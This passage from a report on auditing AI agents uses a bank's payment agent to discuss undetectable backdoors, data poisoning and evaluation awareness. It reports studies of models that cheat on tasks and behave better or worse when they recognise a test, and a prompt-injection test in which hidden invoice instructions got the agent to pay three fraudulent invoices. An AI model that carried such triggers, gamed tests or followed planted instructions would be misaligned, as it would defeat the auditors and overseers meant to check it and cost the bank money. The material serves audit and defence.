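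In the two proofs that cover the weights, the company runs the right training program on unaltered data. It tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer, choosing ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. A certificate that the company ran the right program on the right data would be accurate but would not reveal the backdoor. The bank would also need to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were random. The weakness of this kind of backdoor is that anyone who sees a single altered input can copy the alteration to other inputs.

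These two proofs cover small, simple networks whose first layer stays random, whereas the developer of a large language model trains all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The proofs therefore don't show that the bank's payment agent could contain a backdoor that someone with the weights couldn't detect, but the bank also has no theorem that rules one out.

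Briefly retraining the model may not erase a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network into one of similar size that the usual method of further training leaves unchanged. An auditor who tried to retrain such a model would at least notice that it had not changed.

### Where the premises fail

Srivastava's bounds describe the worst case, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary models behave this way. Each premise behind the bounds can be false, and an auditor can look for ways that it is.

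A hidden behaviour often spreads to other inputs, so the model does not look safe on all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code. The model then advised a bored user to take random expired medicines. If a hidden behaviour appears in one ordinary case in 1,000, testing about 3,000 such cases will probably reveal it.

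Some behaviours appear in a narrower range of situations. The same article describes an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. The model learned to cheat, but it behaved no worse than the regular version on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told the model it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had previously refused.

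The trigger in that study would be rare in a sample of ordinary requests, but an auditor could guess it. How often a trigger appears in testing depends on the test cases, which the auditor chooses. An auditor who lists 500 plausible conditions, such as a deadline, a large sum or the mention of a test, can try each one 20 times in 10,000 tests. This search will probably find the behaviour if the right condition is on the list, but a trigger such as a random 20-digit number won't be.

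Shadow mode tests the system on live cases, so a trigger that is common in live use is likely to appear in the test too. If one live invoice in ten contains the trigger, a sample of 30 has a 95% chance of including it. A car maker could discover the problem with snow this way by testing in the buyer's region. Shadow mode would still miss the fraudster's number, because a patient fraudster won't use it until after the launch, and may use it only once.

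The argument about identical answers does not cover audits with access to training data or weights. An auditor who can search the data may find the examples that planted the behaviour. An auditor with the weights can use a probe that reads internal activity to estimate how often a trigger occurs in live cases, as Srivastava shows. But the auditor also needs to know how accurate the probe is on triggered cases, and usually has no such cases to test it on.

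*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what an attacker can do by poisoning alone. The attacker supplies examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, and the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. So a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with a simple secret rule, given enough examples, but neither did better than chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

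This is more useful after an incident than before a launch, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. A bank that has caught 50 fraudulent invoices could use them to work out the rule and block every invoice that fits it. Kaneko's proof also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' imagined company does.

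How much a clean search is worth therefore depends on who or what might have caused the behaviour.

| Source | Example in the payment agent | How an auditor might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | It misreads amounts in a currency that the vendor never tried | Sampling more widely; shadow mode |
| An accident of training | It invents a matching order when a deadline is close | Guessing the condition; asking the developer which tasks rewarded cheating |
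| An outsider who poisoned the data | It pays one supplier without an order | Searching the training data |
| A capable, hostile developer or vendor | It pays any invoice with a secret 20-digit number | Possibly no way before launch |

A clean search is good evidence against the first kind of fault if the test cases resemble real ones. It is moderate evidence against a trigger that arose by accident in training, because nobody chose the trigger to escape detection and the developer has reason to help. It is weak evidence against a trigger planted by a capable insider, and more black-box testing won't make it much stronger.

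The bank can reduce the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Ordinary software could block any payment that has no matching order and delivery record, even if the agent approves it. The secret number alone would then not get an invoice paid, and a programmer can read and test the blocking rule in a day.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input to the loan model, which can drown out a hidden signal. Rounding the requested amount to the nearest $100 would similarly disrupt a signal in the last digits. Both methods depend on knowing roughly how much an applicant alters, and a company that expected the rounding could hide its signal somewhere else. More noise gives more protection but makes the model's decisions on unaltered applications worse.

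### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can weaken the evidence from a clean search even if nobody has planted a hidden behaviour. If a model behaves badly only when it believes the situation is real, the trigger is missing from any test it recognises but present in nearly all live cases.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where human reviewers scored 0.996. The models also guessed "test" too often, so a model that says it suspects a test may not have detected anything.

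A model can also represent the difference between test prompts and real ones internally without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe of internal activity could distinguish the two in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but not that it affects what the model does.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often evaluation awareness affects a model's decisions. For each transcript from its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and made a real choice because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share of transcripts with such signs was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.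 But according to cheema, Anthropic doesn't say whether those choices made the model look better or worse, so readers can't tell which way to adjust the audit's results. OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Few experiments have measured which way a model's behaviour shifts when it knows it is being tested, and their results conflict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so peralice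 calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, which suggests that its good behaviour around obvious traps may not carry over to real work.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' output mentioned a suspected test in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

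The difference seems to come from what the models thought the test was for. Infobae reports that they respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting it. The figure was 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because the warning looked like one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt, telling a model only that this was a test made no significant difference, while naming the right aim improved results and naming a wrong one made them worse. The test cases and the real ones matched only approximately, and all six models came from one company.

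An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every good score. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves, since OpenAI says that models with higher scores in this test also tended to do better in real use. A bank might use the scores to pick the better of two agents and still misjudge how often that agent will misbehave.

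The auditor can look for the effect by running the same 500 invoices with and without a line saying that this is a test. A large difference means that the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes about the situation. Matching results are harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test in both versions. The auditor can search the agent's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

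### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of its staff's work and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company admits that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

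OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and asks a new model to continue them. If the model uses a tool, such as a command to list files, a second model makes up the tool's output based on records of the original session. An output that contradicts an earlier one can reveal that the session is simulated, and newer models are better at spotting such contradictions. A test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so an auditor can't assume last year's test still works.

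The bank has an advantage here because it has real invoices and real systems. For a tool that only reads and sorts, such as the hospital's referral tool, shadow mode can be indistinguishable from normal use, since the model receives the same letters in the same format and gets no information about what happens to its answers. A payment agent has more ways to detect shadow mode. For example, if it checks the account after sending a payment, the balance will not have changed. The auditor can have the software return a plausible new balance, but that number has to match every later statement, receipt and supplier's reply.

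Small details can also reveal that the agent is being tested, such as a server with "staging" in its name, a supplier called Test Company Ltd or 40 invoices that all arrive in the same second. Before the trial, someone should read everything the agent will see and remove anything that would not appear in normal work. After launch, the bank can compare the agent's decisions on similar invoices during and after the trial. If the agent matched 99% of payments to a real order during the trial and 96% in its first month, the invoices may have changed, or the agent may have behaved better when it could tell that no money was moving.

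## Writing the audit opinion and keeping it valid

The auditor of the bank's payment agent now has to report to a board whose members may read only the first page. A specialist has searched the agent for hidden behaviour and found none. The auditor could report this in either of two ways:

- "The agent has no hidden behaviour."
- "In 120 hours of testing, with access to the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning but not to the model's weights or training data, we found no behaviour that the vendor had not disclosed."

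No search of this kind can support the first sentence. The second would be true even if the agent paid every invoice that carried a secret number. The board also needs to know what the search could have found, so the auditor should add something like "We would probably have noticed favouritism towards any of the bank's 40 largest suppliers, but not a behaviour with a secret trigger."

### Reasonable and limited assurance

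Accountants have standard wording for different strengths of evidence. For work other than auditing or reviewing past financial information, they use the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which defines two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of missing a material error (one that could change a reader's decision) to an acceptably low level, then states a positive conclusion, such as "the vendor's error rate is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. The auditor must summarise the work and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

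Reasonable assurance applies well to a claim about the agent's error rate, because the claim has a clear criterion and can be tested on a sample. IAASB notes that a level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a number, but an AI auditor who has tested 3,000 invoices can calculate an upper limit on the error rate, and so can be more exact than an accountant.

Neither level of assurance suits the claim that the agent has no hidden behaviour. Even limited assurance must be meaningful, which the IAASB defines as likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. Nobody knows what share of hidden behaviours a search like this one would find, so the auditor can't tell how much confidence a clean result deserves. A better model for the search is accountants' "agreed-upon procedures" work, in which they report what they did and found without drawing a conclusion.

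Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by auditors who want their profession to take on this work, adapts methods from traditional IT audits to a fictional loan model. It advises auditors to state the audit's scope, criteria and period, along with any limits on access, and to avoid implying certainty about future performance. It also links direct tests of a model to reasonable assurance, and reviews of controls and documents to limited assurance. This division is too simple, because reasonable assurance can also require tests of controls, and 120 hours of direct testing may provide little evidence about whether a model has a secret trigger.

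Compact points out that no settled standard covers assurance of a single AI system. If an AI auditor offers "reasonable assurance", the bank should therefore ask which standard the auditor followed. Auditors may cite ISAE 3000 only if they meet all its relevant requirements, including those on independence and on quality control within their firm.

### A specimen page of findings

ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to give separate conclusions, at different levels of assurance, on different parts of a subject. The invented page below does this for the payment agent as it ran on 1 December 2026, with the model, prompt and tools in use that day.

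| Claim | Evidence | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the model named in the contract | 160 short answers from the live endpoint over four days, compared with those of known models | Supported | Whether another model handles a small share of requests |
| It makes a wrong payment on fewer than one invoice in 500 | 3,000 of last year's invoices, chosen at random | Supported: no wrong payments, so the rate is probably below one in 1,000 | How it handles new kinds of invoice |
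| Its account cannot change a supplier's bank details | 30 attempts by the auditor, signed in as the agent | Supported: all 30 failed | Whether someone will widen the account's permissions later |
| It ignores instructions hidden in invoices | 200 invoices with no matching order, each with a hidden instruction to pay, written by a specialist over two weeks | Not supported: the agent paid three | How often a more skilled attacker would succeed |
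| The vendor's own training data favours no supplier | None: the vendor refused access | No conclusion | Whether the data contains planted examples |
| The agent has no undisclosed behaviour of consequence | 120 hours of searching, without weights or training data | No conclusion: the search found none | Whether it has a behaviour with a rare or secret trigger |

The auditor should express the error rate in dollars. If the agent handles 60,000 invoices a year and pays those under $10,000 by itself, a rate of one in 1,000 means 60 wrong payments, totaling at most $600,000.

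The page has no overall grade, because a board that read "three claims out of six" would not know which three. If the bank insists on a single opinion, the accountants' terms are useful. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the vendor's claims "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects them because the errors are serious and widespread. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to conclude because too much evidence is missing.

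The IAASB also requires the auditor to request a signed statement from the audited party that it has shared all the relevant information it knows of. The payment agent's auditor could ask the vendor to sign that it knows of no undisclosed trigger. This is weak evidence, since the vendor may be unaware of a trigger or may lie. But if the vendor refuses to sign, the auditor should reconsider how far to trust its other answers.

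### Deciding what to do with the findings

The bank, not the auditor, decides whether to use the agent. It can approve the agent, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or defer the decision until the auditor has more access.

Unconditional approval would be hard to justify, since the agent paid three fraudulent invoices. Refusal would make sense if no condition on approval could contain a fault, for example if the agent's account could change bank details and the vendor couldn't prevent it. Deferral is worthwhile only if the missing evidence can be obtained and could change the decision. The vendor's own training data may meet both tests, because a specialist could search a small dataset in a few days. The bank should set an end date for the deferral, or staff may start relying on the trial installation.

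Approval with conditions is probably the best choice for this agent. The conditions should reduce the bank's reliance on the claims the auditor couldn't verify.

- **Narrow permissions.** The agent can pay only suppliers already on the bank's list, so a secret trigger can't send money to a stranger.
- **Human approval of irreversible acts.** A person approves any payment that the bank couldn't recover. Holding other payments for a day gives staff time to cancel them.
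- **Logging.** The bank's own systems record every action, in a log that the agent can't edit.
- **A tested fallback.** Staff process a day's invoices without the agent before launch, and again every few months.
- **The right to leave.** The bank can end the contract without penalty if the vendor changes the model without notice or refuses a retest, and it keeps its records in a usable form.

The auditor should test the conditions too. If the bank adds a rule that blocks payments with no matching order, the auditor can run the 200 altered invoices again to check that none gets through.

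### Changes that void the opinion

The findings describe the agent as it was on the day of the test, and it may change afterward. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August discussion paper, lists changes to a generative AI product's models, prompts, guardrails and information retrieval. Most changes invalidate only some of the findings.

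| Change | Example | Findings to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the old one | Identity, error rate, hidden instructions, undisclosed behaviour |
| New prompt | The vendor tells the agent to hurry overdue invoices | Error rate, hidden instructions, undisclosed behaviour |
| New data source | The agent starts reading suppliers' emails | Error rate, hidden instructions, undisclosed behaviour |
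| New tool | The agent can now issue refunds | All except identity and training data |
| New customers, suppliers or patients | The bank buys a company with foreign suppliers | Error rate, undisclosed behaviour |

The finding about bank details still holds for a new model, because the bank's systems enforce that limit regardless of the model's output. If the vendor trained the new model on more of its own data, the bank should ask again to see that data.

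Performance can also decline when nobody has changed the product. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's quality rules call for retesting a released product when its design changes, so gradual drift may not trigger a retest. Hospitals can't rely on the FDA's adverse event database to warn them either. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, the database can't capture gradual decline because such decline isn't a reportable event.

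Under ISAE 3000, auditors have no duty to do further tests after the date of their report, but they must respond if they learn of facts that might have changed it. The bank therefore has to monitor the agent or pay someone else to do so.

### Noticing an update that nobody announced

The contract should require the vendor to give notice before it makes any change listed in the table, and to keep the product on a fixed version of the model until the bank agrees to move. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate both terms with their model suppliers. The FDA's paper also raises the idea of a voluntary confidential file in which a model's developer could commit to announcing updates. But the developer may not tell the vendor about a change, so the bank also needs its own tests.

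One way to detect changes to a model is to run a fixed set of cases every night and compare the results with earlier ones. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether this would be enough to detect a change that a cloud supplier made without notice. In its 2026 paper, the FDA asked the whole industry about the wider problem of such changes.

Suppose the bank runs the same 300 invoices through a staging copy of the agent each night. Between two and six decisions usually differ from the night before, because the model's answers vary. If 25 differ one morning, something has probably changed. An update that alters one decision in 100 would change only about three of the 300, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. An update that alters one in 1,000 has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of changing none of them. The nightly test can detect large changes but may miss small ones that still matter.

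The staging copy must call the same endpoint as the live agent, or the test will miss changes to that endpoint. The bank should also repeat the identity test every week or so, which should be cheap, since Parikh's audit of 96 endpoints cost $7.20. Identity tests can miss a new prompt, but the nightly invoices may reveal it. If either test gives an unusual result, the bank should ask the vendor what changed and have staff approve every payment until the vendor answers.

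### Approving changes in advance

The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change.

A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer seek approval for specific changes as part of its application for the device. FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) describes the plan's three parts. The first lists the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the updated model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

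The staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to make detection faster, provided accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application. To use the system with a different dose of its imaging drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

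A real case is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Fibresolve's plan required an updated version to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the manufacturer had to check that the update was no worse for subgroups of patients.

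These plans can't cover a new intended use or a change that nobody foresaw. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that the plans don't permit unrestricted replacement of the model. This seriously limits a product built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't describe next year's model in advance. The manufacturer could describe the tests that any new model must pass, but the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes. In its August paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models.

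The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the manufacturer defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Of those plans, 74% described how the manufacturer would tell users about changes, most often through new labelling or instructions for use. A hospital could easily miss a notice given that way, so it should ask whether a device has a plan and request direct notice of each update.

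A bank can apply the same idea by agreeing with its vendor and auditor which changes need only a rerun of the existing tests. After a correction to the prompt, it might be enough that the agent still makes no wrong payment on the 3,000 invoices, while giving the agent a new tool would require a new audit.

### How long an opinion should last

An audit opinion should expire at the first change that voids it, and after a fixed period even if nothing seems to have changed. An opinion valid for a year could still be in force several versions after the model it describes. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by December Gray Swan was publishing results for GPT-6.2. Six months might suit the payment agent, because suppliers and fraudsters change their habits. A tool that only sorts documents could reasonably have a longer period.

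Suppose a full audit takes eight weeks and the vendor replaces the model every 16 weeks. If the bank switches to each new version on its release day, it will run an unaudited model half the time. If it keeps the old version until the audit of the new one is finished, it will always run an audited model, but the contract must require the vendor to keep the old version available for those eight weeks. The bank might still have to switch early if someone finds a serious security flaw in the old version.

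Retests can cost less than the first audit. The auditor already knows which of the 3,000 invoices the agent should pay, so running them again takes little work. The auditor should still replace some each time, in case the vendor has tuned the agent to them. The search for undisclosed behaviour is harder to shorten, because a new model may have entirely different faults.

### Whether audits create false confidence

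Critics object that a signed report can make an organisation less careful. Staff who hear that the agent "passed" may stop checking its work, and the board may raise the agent's payment limit to $50,000. Few of them will read the table whose last column lists the limits of the evidence.

Compact says the audit report should manage expectations by stressing that it describes the past. Careful wording helps but is probably not enough. The IAASB has a stricter rule for reports whose wording is set by law. If readers might misunderstand the conclusion and further explanation wouldn't prevent it, the auditor must turn the work down unless the law requires them to accept it. An auditor of AI systems could apply the same rule to a vendor that wants a one-line certificate for its website.

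A stronger reply is that without an audit the bank would be relying on the vendor's brochure, and would not know that the agent had paid three fraudulent invoices. This justifies the tests that would have exposed a fault if there was one. It is a weaker justification for the search for hidden behaviour, which was likely to find nothing even if the agent had a secret trigger. After a clean search, the bank should therefore still refuse the agent any permission it would have refused before.

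To check whether the report has made staff complacent, the auditor can also plant errors in the larger payments they approve, as with the loan officers' drafts. If staff catch 39 of 60 errors before the report circulates but only 28 of 60 similar ones a month afterwards, the report has probably made them less careful. The bank should then tell them what the audit did not establish and repeat the test.
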